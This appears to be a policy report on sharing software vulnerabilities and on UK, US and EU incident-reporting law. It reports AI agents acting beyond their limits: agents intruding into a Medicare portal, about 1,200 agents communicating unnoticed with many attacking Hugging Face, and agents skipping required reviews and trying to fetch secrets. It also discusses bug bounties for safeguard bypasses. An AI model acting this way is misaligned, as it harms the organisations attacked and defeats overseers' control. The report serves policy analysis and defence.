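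3. The supplier reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and starts on a fix. The two sides agree a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives suppliers 90 days to issue a patch.
4. The supplier releases the patch and tells customers which versions need it.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks later so that operators have time to install the patch.

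If attackers start using the flaw before the agreed date, the supplier and the finder will usually publish early.

The procedure works well for a flaw in one company's product, but much less well for a component like Log4j, which many suppliers had built into their products. If the fastest supplier releases its patch as soon as it is ready, attackers can study it and attack the slower suppliers' customers. If everybody waits for the slowest supplier, the fastest one's customers stay exposed even though a fix exists. Somebody also has to identify all the suppliers, usually without a complete inventory.

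The response to Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in processor chips made by Intel and other companies, ran into several of these difficulties. Researchers told the chip makers in mid-2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Before then, operating system developers had to write protections, and Linux developers work largely in public. Outsiders noticed the unusual changes and began to guess the reason, so the companies published on 3 January instead. Intel had warned some of its large customers before publication but not the US government's cyber response team, which learned of the flaws when the public did.

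The secret lasted about six months even though many engineers at several companies knew it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn more people early. The episode also shows why a company shouldn't decide alone whom to warn. Intel had good commercial reasons to warn its customers, but less reason to think about the government or a small company that rented out computers.

### How many operators should hear early?

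Each extra operator that receives an early warning can protect itself sooner, perhaps by disconnecting the faulty program from the internet until the patch is ready. Each one is also another place from which the secret can leak. A small calculation shows how the two effects compare. All of its numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the trade-off visible:

- The same flaw affects 10,000 operators.
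- Each operator that receives a warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it before the patch is ready, independently of the others.
- There is a 10% chance that attackers find the flaw by themselves in that time.
- An operator that receives a warning can protect itself completely.
- The exchange warns the most important operators first. The top 10 account for 40% of the harm that attackers could do, the top 100 for 60% and the top 1,000 for 80%.

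If the exchange warns *n* operators, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.999ⁿ. Attackers don't learn of the flaw only if no operator leaks it and they fail to find it themselves, so the chance that they learn of it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ). Multiplying this by the share of harm that protection doesn't yet prevent gives the expected harm, as a percentage of what attackers could do if nobody had any protection. The last column repeats the calculation with a 50% chance that attackers find the flaw themselves.

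| Operators warned | Chance that attackers learn of the flaw | Harm still unprotected | Expected harm | Expected harm if attackers' own chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 60% | 6.5% | 30.3% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 40% | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 | 66.9% | 20% | 13.4% | 16.3% |

When attackers have only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, warning ten operators gives the best result of the four options, and warning 1,000 is worse than warning nobody. When their chance is 50%, warning 1,000 is best, because secrecy is less useful if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. As cheap open-weight models get better at finding flaws, an exchange should probably warn more operators than it would have a few years ago.

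The assumptions make longer lists look better than they are in one respect, because many small operators could not protect themselves on the day they heard. Leaks aren't really independent either, because an attacker who broke into the exchange's own systems could take every warning at once. On the other hand, an exchange can limit what a warning reveals, for example by telling operators to block outside access to a program until Friday without explaining the flaw. An attacker who saw the message would know which program to search but would still have to find the flaw.

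### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports an unpatched flaw admits that it has one, and may worry about an inspection or a fine if a regulator is present. This is a concern with Gold Eagle because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank regulators, is part of the Treasury. In London, the Financial Conduct Authority, also a regulator, attends the Bank of England's frontier AI forum.

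Competition law can also discourage sharing. If several rival banks discuss a supplier's poor security and then all stop buying from it, the supplier could accuse them of a boycott, even if they acted only to protect their customers. A contract may also forbid a bank to disclose what it learns about a supplier's software, and government warnings may contain classified information that few engineers at a water company have clearance to read.

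Companies also fear lawsuits. If thieves later steal customers' data through the flaw, the customers' lawyers could use the company's own warning to prove that it knew, so staying silent can be safer for the company even when it's worse for everyone else.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses many of these worries. It gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share information about threats, apply defensive measures or monitor their networks. According to Mondaq, it also protects cooperation from antitrust law, keeps shared information confidential and limits how regulators can use it against the companies that shared it. But Congress passed the act more than a decade before Gold Eagle existed, and Mondaq advises companies to check whether their activities there qualify. The act covers voluntary sharing. A separate rule that makes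 reporting serious incidents compulsory is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

### A law that keeps running out

The act was due to expire in September 2025. Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Congress has also let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

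The House of Representatives has passed a longer renewal, to 2035, as Section 1706 of the annual defence bill. The section would also define AI in the act and require the government to be able to share warnings in real time. Thirty-five business associations, from industries including banking, health care and water, asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section in the final bill.

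Long-term renewal of the information-sharing law is stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs its homeland security committee, insists that any such renewal include a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). By November the standoff had lasted more than a year, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). In July the Senate also failed to start debating the defence bill, by 50 votes to 46, after Democrats objected to Trump's military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost.

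In early December, negotiators were finishing the defence bill. Lawmakers expected that Congress could attach it to a temporary spending bill the following week, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). Senate Democrats wanted the spending deal to cut off money for the Iran war, which the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee rejected. The legal basis for sharing software flaws therefore depended partly on the dispute over war funding, and it wasn't clear whether the final defence bill would keep Section 1706.

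Sharing would remain legal if the act lapsed again. Mondaq suggests that companies in Gold Eagle might get some protection from their participation contracts. But a contract with the government can't stop a customer who never signed it from suing, or exempt rival companies from antitrust law. Cautious companies would probably have a lawyer review each warning before they sent it, which would use up much of the time an exchange is supposed to save. Another extension of a few months would avoid the immediate problem but give companies little reason to build permanent connections to the exchange.

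### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

Sometimes the weakness is in the AI model itself, and the warning has to go to the developer. A hospital or an outside researcher might find a way past the safeguards of a model that many products use. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report such methods. The NCSC and AISI broadly support the idea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

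The two agencies advise developers to define what counts as a successful bypass, and to deal with known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more. Reports should have unique identifiers and be easy for another person to reproduce. Reproducibility matters because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The agencies also warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

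An exchange would have to answer several open questions, including how to tell whether a flaw has been fixed and how serious it is. A supplier can usually tell from the code whether it has fixed a software flaw, but a developer who retrains a model to resist one method of bypassing its safeguards may find that a slightly different version still works. Severity is also hard to judge, since the same bypass could be trivial in a tool that suggests recipes and serious in a hospital tool that can change patients' records. The hospital knows about its tool, but the developer may not.

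Some methods also work on several companies' models, which creates the same problem as a shared component. The NCSC and AISI asked how companies might cooperate on these methods. Someone who finds such a method could tell one developer and leave the others exposed, or tell all of them and accept a greater risk of a leak. An exchange with several developers as members would at least know whom to contact. Gold Eagle could perhaps take on this role, but its published purpose is to deal with software flaws.

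### Small operators and foreign governments

The June order tells CISA to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". But a rural hospital with a frontier model and no security engineer would mostly get a list of problems it couldn't fix.

Such a hospital buys nearly all of its software, so it gains most if its suppliers join the exchange. It would receive finished patches sooner, and its one technician could use a good ranking to decide which to install first. It would still lack the temporary protection that larger members could put in place during the weeks before the patch. A trade association could help by holding one seat for hundreds of small operators. This would add only one recipient to the list, and the association could prepare simple instructions to send when the patch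 appears.

Operators also need help with installation. Section 1706 would require the government to be able to offer technical assistance to outside organisations that use the shared information. This work would probably fall largely to CISA, despite its staff cuts. CISA has a named role in Gold Eagle, though not in the Super Intelligence Force. States may also be able to help. In August California announced a programme to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure.

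The order does not mention access for foreign governments, and the White House described the infrastructure companies in Gold Eagle as American. A British hospital may well run the same database program as an American one. Under normal coordinated disclosure, the supplier would release the patch to both on the same day, but the American hospital might hear about the vulnerability weeks earlier if it or its trade association belonged to the exchange.

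The NCSC works closely with American agencies and may learn of some flaws informally, but it can't count on this, since Washington has already blocked AISI from testing new American models once. Britain could set up its own exchange, but most of the developers it would need are American and subject to US export controls. The United States also has a practical reason to let some foreigners in, because volunteers all over the world maintain widely used free components, and Gold Eagle can't get a component fixed without telling its maintainer.

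## The case for legal duties and a single AI regulator

An exchange like Gold Eagle receives only what companies choose to report. Supporters of legislation therefore expect that a taskforce that cannot compel companies to report will learn of the worst incidents late or not at all. They want the law to require AI companies to report serious incidents and to let ministers give orders in an emergency. Many also want a single regulator for AI. Parliament could adopt any one of these measures without the others, and the case for a duty to report is stronger than the case for a new regulator.

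### How long two warnings took

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, officials couldn't investigate what the agent had done or warn other agencies with similar systems.

The July attack on Hugging Face came to light much faster:

- From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked the company during a test of their cyber abilities.
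- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
- On 26 August OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack.

About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

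A legal reporting deadline might not have helped much in July. Such deadlines normally run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI could not have reported its own role before discovering it. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline would have saved Australia nearly 12 weeks if OpenAI knew in June, but almost no time if it found out in September.

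Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that the Medicare incident "took months to be detected and disclosed". She argued that mandatory reporting would work only if companies also monitored their agents as they ran. Her employer sells security products, but the July timeline supports her. To prevent late warnings, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records, as well as report what they find.

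Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, provide some evidence that voluntary reporting leaves gaps. More than 300 businesses voluntarily reported attacks in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, but the government believes many significant cases go unreported. It plans to use a separate National Security Bill to require medium and large businesses to report them.

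### What supporters want from Parliament

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The government missed the deadline to reply and has made no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry.

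The committee's report was about human rights, so it only indirectly supports a law on shared vulnerabilities. But both problems arise because responsibility for AI is split among regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI and none is dedicated to it. A person harmed by a model and a hospital with a faulty one may both find that no regulator has authority over the developer.

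In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made proposals that fit the problem more closely. According to Whittaker's summary, it wanted an AI bill to require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Under the proposals, ministers could also demand information from a company, direct its actions and restrict access to a model in a crisis. The Centre based its plan on Britain's approach to biological threats, and wanted regular exercises with the leading AI companies.

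Suppose attackers find a way to make one popular model steal records from any product built on it. Under these powers, ministers could order the developer to disable the feature at fault the same day. But they would need to know who used the feature, because hospitals and banks might lose a tool they relied on. The order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

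In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more drastic power, an emergency "kill switch" for data centres and AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the plan, but the government did not. Data centres would have to install the equipment and practise using it, and could challenge a shutdown order in the High Court. The switch could stop a dangerous system in Britain, but not an agent attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Texas.

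### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations on essential services. It would bring four new groups under the rules, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*:

- Medium and large data centres, which Ofcom would regulate.
- Medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. The Information Commission, until September the Information Commissioner's Office, would supervise them.
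- Large load controllers, which manage the electricity use of smart appliances such as car chargers. Their regulators would be Ofgem and the energy department.
- Critical suppliers, which regulators could designate because an essential or digital service depends on them.

To justify the power over suppliers, the government cites a June 2024 attack on a company that provided pathology services to the NHS. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the attack contributed to a patient's death.

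The bill would also require operators to report breaches earlier, including those that could have a significant impact but haven't yet disrupted a service, such as when criminals have entered a hospital's systems but not locked them. Operators would send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, each to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time.

Data centres, managed service providers and digital services would also have to tell customers likely to have been harmed. They would do so after submitting the full report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), so a hospital might wait three days or more to learn of a break-in at its IT supplier.

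Ministers could direct regulators or the companies they supervise to respond to an imminent threat to national security. Their directions could require a company to monitor its systems more closely or separate a high-risk network from the rest, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). A taskforce with access to this power could turn a request to energy and water companies into an order. But the power covers only threats to national security, so ministers might be unable to use it if the threat came from an ordinary criminal gang exploiting the same flaw.

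As introduced, the bill set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The 4% rose to 10% for a company that defied a national security direction. A company with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion could face a fine of £80 million for a serious breach, almost five times the current maximum.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. But most of its duties would not start when it passed. Ministers would have to consult on and make secondary legislation (detailed rules made under an Act) before the new reporting deadlines, the data centre rules or even the powers of direction took effect.

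Regulators would get clearer rights to share information two months after the bill became law, which would help a taskforce sooner than the new reports would. The government plans to limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Britain could therefore use this route to warn Australia, but not Japan, about an escaped agent.

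### Operators or AI developers?

In February 2026 the government opposed any special treatment of AI in the bill. The minister told MPs that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority, and called the bill "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. By October, after the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, the government was willing to consider AI-specific measures.

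In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that ministers would only "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" near misses, with no timetable and no new power. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. This partly answers her complaint about powers, but the details still depend on consultation and secondary legislation.

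Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. In *Cyber security*, Miller described a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which somebody had lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

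Both accounts describe a power that ministers may use, rather than a duty on every developer to report. Smith also thought a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. That is possible, but a regulator would first have to designate the developer. Unless regulators designate developers or ministers write a new duty into the secondary legislation, the obligation to report will fall mainly on the organisations an agent breaks into and on those organisations' suppliers.

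Operators that are attacked often know the least about what happened. An NHS trust can report a break-in to its network but may not know whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, or which model the agent used. The model's developer may have a complete record of the agent's actions. Requiring developers to report incidents would therefore provide information that operators can't, especially when one agent has broken into organisations in several industries.

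Even good reports might not reach the right experts. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the bill did not require anyone to share incident data with AISI. The evidence also includes criticism of the tests for a reportable incident, which rely on quantities such as the number of users and the area affected. A small incident may be important if the model behaved in a way nobody had predicted and many other products use it.

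### What European law requires

The European Union already has separate laws that impose reporting duties on operators and AI developers. Its network security directive, NIS2, requires organisations in 18 sectors to send a warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The British bill follows a similar timetable. The AI Act applies to companies that develop AI, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

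The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties took effect in September 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026). The Act comes closest to addressing shared vulnerabilities because it places the reporting duty on the company whose product contains the flaw.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Main deadlines | Near misses |
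|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulations of 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital services | Incidents with a significant effect on the service | 72 hours | No duty |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The same, plus the four new groups | Incidents that have or could have a significant impact | 24 hours, then 72 hours | No general duty |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Voluntary |
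| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | No duty |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Voluntary |

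A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines for reporting under the AI Act. Developers who follow it make their first report within two days if a model has contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cyber security breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta refused. These deadlines are longer than those for operators, perhaps because it takes longer to establish that a model caused an incident, but five days would be too long for an agent that is still spreading.

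If an AI agent entered a French hospital's network and read patient records without disrupting care, the hospital might have to report it under NIS2 because the intrusion could have caused severe disruption. The developer would have to decide whether the event met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which mostly concerns harm that has already happened. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), several other laws could apply, depending on who used the agent and for what. The EU does require developers to report serious incidents, but its threshold could miss the incidents that would give the earliest warning.

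British companies that sell software in the EU have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act, but they send their reports to European authorities. The NCSC may hear about a flaw in a British company's product only if the company or a European agency passes the report on.

None of these laws generally forces a company to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. China, by contrast, has since September 2021 required suppliers to tell the government about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably contributed to greater use of unknown flaws by hackers based in China. Officials who collect unpatched flaws can be tempted to use them, and the flaws can also be stolen. The European approach avoids much of this risk, but it relies on voluntary disclosure until the first attack.

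### Near misses

A near miss can show a weakness before it does any damage. Miller's employer, HelmGuard, which has a commercial interest in the subject, monitored its own AI agents and found them skipping required reviews and adding unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but other defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where someone who checked only the result could easily have missed them.

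If several companies saw the same model attempt the same thing, AISI could warn the developer and other users before an attempt succeeded. According to Miller, the bill would not require companies to report such an event. The Cabinet Office has said it will work out any further measures with technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

Aviation offers a possible model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental breach if the person reports it within ten days. People now voluntarily send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that confidentiality and protection from punishment can produce many reports without a legal duty.

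However, a pilot usually knows when two aircraft came too close, whereas a company may not know what its agents did overnight. Pilots also share a fairly clear idea of what counts as dangerous. If companies had to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, they could send thousands of trivial reports a day.

A workable reporting duty would probably start with a few serious events, such as an agent entering another organisation's system or getting around a control meant to contain it. Developers would have to report these even if no harm followed. Less serious events could go into a voluntary scheme that protected those who reported them. This rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion as soon as the company discovered it, without first deciding how much harm the intrusion had caused.

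### One regulator or several

The Joint Committee wants a single regulator for AI. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber security, the Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend new industries for regulation, according to Mondaq. Lord Holmes, who had earlier introduced a bill for a single AI regulator, supported him. Lord Tarassenko instead sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI. The government has rejected the idea of a single regulator.

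The choice matters because shared vulnerabilities differ. A flaw in an ordinary software component such as Log4j has nothing to do with how a company develops AI, so an AI regulator would have little reason to deal with it, and Lord Birt's office would be better suited. An AI regulator would have an advantage when the weakness was in a model, because it could question the developer directly without first showing that a bank or a power station depended on the model.

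Lord Birt also argued that the bill leaves out too much of the economy. It does not cover retail or car manufacturing. Recent cyberattacks stopped Marks & Spencer taking online orders for weeks and closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the carmaker and its suppliers. But the attackers reportedly reached Marks & Spencer through a third party, so better security at IT suppliers might protect such companies indirectly.

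Opponents of a single regulator question whether it would understand each industry's equipment. The energy industry relies on turbines, substations and gas pipes, while a cloud company mostly runs ordinary computers, and the government cites this difference as its reason for having twelve cyber regulators. A single office would still need specialists in each industry. If it hired them from existing regulators, the new organisation would have much the same staff. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords that he preferred existing regulators to apply common principles while considering their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

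The regulators' evidence also weakens the case for creating a single AI regulator. They told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough. Regulators have an interest in protecting their roles, but a new body would face the same shortage of specialists.

A single AI regulator would also take time to set up. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023 and gave its enforcement to Ofcom, an established regulator, yet the first main safety duties took effect only in March 2025. A new regulator would probably take longer.

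The strongest argument for a single regulator is therefore that no sector regulator fully supervises AI developers. Parliament could have one body receive and investigate developers' reports, while leaving repairs at hospitals and power stations to existing regulators. AISI has much of the expertise needed, but developers currently cooperate with it on testing and might share less if it could fine them. Giving enforcement powers to a separate body would reduce that problem, although that body would need its own technical staff.

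### Old rules and too many reports

The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, and it was still before Parliament 29 months later. If frontier cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, the slower of the two rates AISI has described, they doubled three times in that time. The change in AI policy between February and October 2026 also shows how quickly a reasonable-looking draft can become outdated.

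The bill would let ministers change the rules through secondary legislation, for example by adding sectors or security requirements. This is faster than passing a new Act but gives Parliament less control. Smith complained that the AI amendment arrived so late that peers and MPs would have little chance to examine it, and a power over AI companies worldwide is poorly suited to a hurried debate. Ministers could ease the trade-off between speed and scrutiny by putting the basic duty to report in the Act and leaving technical definitions to secondary legislation.

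Strict rules might also delay the models that defenders need. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Tighter regulation could explain the difference, but Britain has no general AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain at least some of the British figure. A duty to report incidents is less likely to delay a release than a requirement to get permission first.

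The volume of reports is a more immediate problem. Only about one in 23 of the attacks reported to the NCSC in the year to August was nationally significant. The bill would require more organisations to report more incidents, and the planned ransomware rules would add further reports. According to another submission on the bill published by UK Parliament, regulators would need more capacity than the bill assumed as AI increased the speed and number of attacks.

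Regulators could recover the full cost of their work from the companies they supervise, which should help them hire staff. The *Summary of the Bill* describes no similar funding for the NCSC, even though the NCSC would receive copies of the reports. Officials could use AI to group reports that appear to involve the same product, if every report names the affected software, supplier and model where the operator knows them. But the initial notice need only contain basic information about the organisation, the service and the incident, so the details needed to connect a hospital's report with a bank's might not arrive until the third day.

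## Taking one shared vulnerability from first report to repair

A vulnerability report protects nobody until an operator acts on it, and several organisations usually have to do something first. A hypothetical case shows where they lose time. An engineer at a bank uses a frontier model to examine the remote-access program that staff use to log in to the bank's systems from home, and finds that an outsider can get in without a password. The manufacturer of a hospital's body scanner uses the same program to maintain the machine remotely, and an electricity network's engineers use it to reach the control computers in substations.

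No British taskforce has yet handled such a case. The best evidence about the individual steps comes from the Log4j flaw of 2021, the UK government's repairs to its own systems, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November 2026.

### Receiving and confirming the report

The bank tells the supplier and the NCSC. Both need to know which version of the program has the flaw, how to reproduce it, whether anyone is already exploiting it and who else knows. The report can be delayed by several days while the bank's lawyers decide what it may say. If the report then arrives on a Friday evening at an address that nobody monitors, it also goes unread over the weekend.

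The supplier then confirms the flaw by reproducing it on a copy of the program set up like the bank's, with help from the NCSC if necessary. AISI can estimate how soon other AI models might find the same flaw, which gives the taskforce some idea of how long it will stay secret. AISI has some experience of using models on working systems. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers spent two weeks using models to search their own research platform for set-up mistakes.

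Confirming one flaw may take only hours, but the report could wait much longer in a queue. Mythos reportedly uncovered 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in a single month of Project Glasswing, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can grow:

- The taskforce receives 60 reports a day and its staff can check 40.
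- The backlog therefore grows by 20 reports a day and reaches 600 after 30 days.
- If staff take reports in order, one that arrives on day 30 waits 15 days (600 ÷ 40) before anybody looks at it.

If half the reports were duplicates and software merged them on arrival, staff would have only 30 a day to check and no backlog would form. Joshua Copeland, a security director, told TechTarget he wanted Gold Eagle to detect duplicates, set a minimum standard of evidence and have independent experts validate the reports.

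### What automated triage can miss

Triage means sorting reports to decide which ones deserve attention first. An AI model can do some of it, but it will sometimes reject a report of a genuine flaw. Suppose 12 of the 60 daily reports are genuine, and a model rejects three-quarters of the 48 false ones and 5% of the genuine ones. Staff would then have about 23 reports a day to check, well within their capacity of 40. But the model would also reject 0.6 genuine reports a day, or 18 a month, and the report of the remote-access flaw could be one of them.

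The staff would have time for about 17 more checks a day. If they used that time to re-examine rejected reports at random, they could check roughly 45% of them and recover about eight of the 18 lost flaws. A taskforce should therefore not cut its checking staff as soon as automated triage clears the backlog.

The UK government has tried this kind of sorting on its own code. In its first pilot, teams at nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search code the government had already published. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. That is about £32 per finding, excluding the pay of the people who did the checking. Some findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered with other protections.

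One team's AI agents lowered the rating of a finding after they established that a backup mechanism was in place, which saved people from treating a minor problem as urgent. But the same reasoning could go wrong in the remote-access case if an agent assumed that a firewall protected the hospital's scanner and nobody checked. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them. It also found that the way a team organised the work, by giving models narrow tasks in a structured sequence, mattered more than which leading model it used.

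Ministers usually cite a larger total for two pilots together. The published figure rose from the Cabinet Office's "over a thousand" in October to more than 1,300 across 18 departments in December, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian news report that cites British parliamentary documents, gives 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code.

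These totals count weaknesses in code, not attacks that the government prevented. They don't show how many weaknesses were serious or how long the repairs took. The government said it had fixed every critical one and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them. It could correct much of this code itself, whereas the bank, the hospital and the electricity network have to wait for the supplier to repair the remote-access program.

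### Finding out who has the program

The supplier's customer list is the obvious place to start. It includes the bank and the electricity network but not the hospital, because the scanner's manufacturer bought the program and installed it with the machine. The hospital's IT staff may never have heard of the program.

Sector regulators would have to ask their operators which version of the program they run, whether anyone can reach it from the internet and what it connects to. An operator that doesn't know whether it has the program should count as exposed until it finds out, because otherwise the organisations with the worst software records would look the safest.

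This step caused much of the trouble with Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the technical staff and procedures to act on that knowledge. Few organisations could do this quickly enough.

British departments had similar weaknesses. In January 2025, the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported that a 2024 assessment had found significant gaps in the cyber resilience of 58 critical government IT systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* adds that basic controls, including keeping track of equipment and software, were at a low level across departments. Departments may have improved since, but a central taskforce couldn't assume that a department would give it a complete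 answer on the first day.

Scanning from outside can fill some of the gaps. The government's Vulnerability Monitoring Service checks 6,000 public bodies for around 1,000 types of weakness. According to the Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service*, it examines systems visible from the internet, and public bodies have to register the web addresses they want monitored. It could therefore find the hospital's copy of the program if the hospital had registered and its scanner's connection was visible from outside. It would miss a copy inside the hospital's network, and private banks and electricity companies cannot use the service.

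### Ranking by harm

A flaw usually gets the same basic severity score wherever it appears. The Log4j flaw scored 10 out of 10, but that didn't help a hospital decide which machine to repair first. To rank the three operators, the taskforce needs to know what an attacker could reach through the program and what the operator could still do without it.

At the bank, say, the program gives access to an ordinary office computer, and an attacker would need another login to reach the payment system. The hospital's scanner shares a network with patients' records, so an attacker could get from the scanner to the records. The electricity network's copy gives direct access to equipment that can cut off a district's power. In this case, the electricity network should get help first, then the hospital, even though the bank found the flaw and probably has the most people working on it.

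Energy and health regulators can judge the consequences for their own industries, and the NCSC can judge how easily an attacker could cause them. Delays arise when each regulator believes its industry should come first, or when operators can't say what the program connects to.

The ranking also has to account for combinations of minor weaknesses, a concern that financial firms raised with the FCA. The bank, for example, would be in a much worse position if its staff used the same password for the office computer and the payment system. The taskforce should therefore revise the ranking when operators send new information, and somebody has to keep asking them for it.

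### Warning operators before the news spreads

Under coordinated disclosure, the supplier would hear before most operators did. The Log4j case shows how this can break down even when nobody behaves badly. The Cyber Safety Review Board reconstructed the main events:

- On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the volunteers who maintain Log4j.
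- On 29 November the volunteers began to review the code for a fix, in a forum that anyone could read.
- On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, and reports of attacks followed.
- On 10 December Apache released the fix, earlier than it had planned.
- On 17 December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

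Apache had decided it couldn't keep the flaw secret, because too many people used Log4j. The board thought it reasonable to suspect that the Chinese company had worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix, but couldn't confirm it. Frontier models make it faster to work out a flaw from its fix, so a taskforce should have its warning ready before any part of a repair becomes public.

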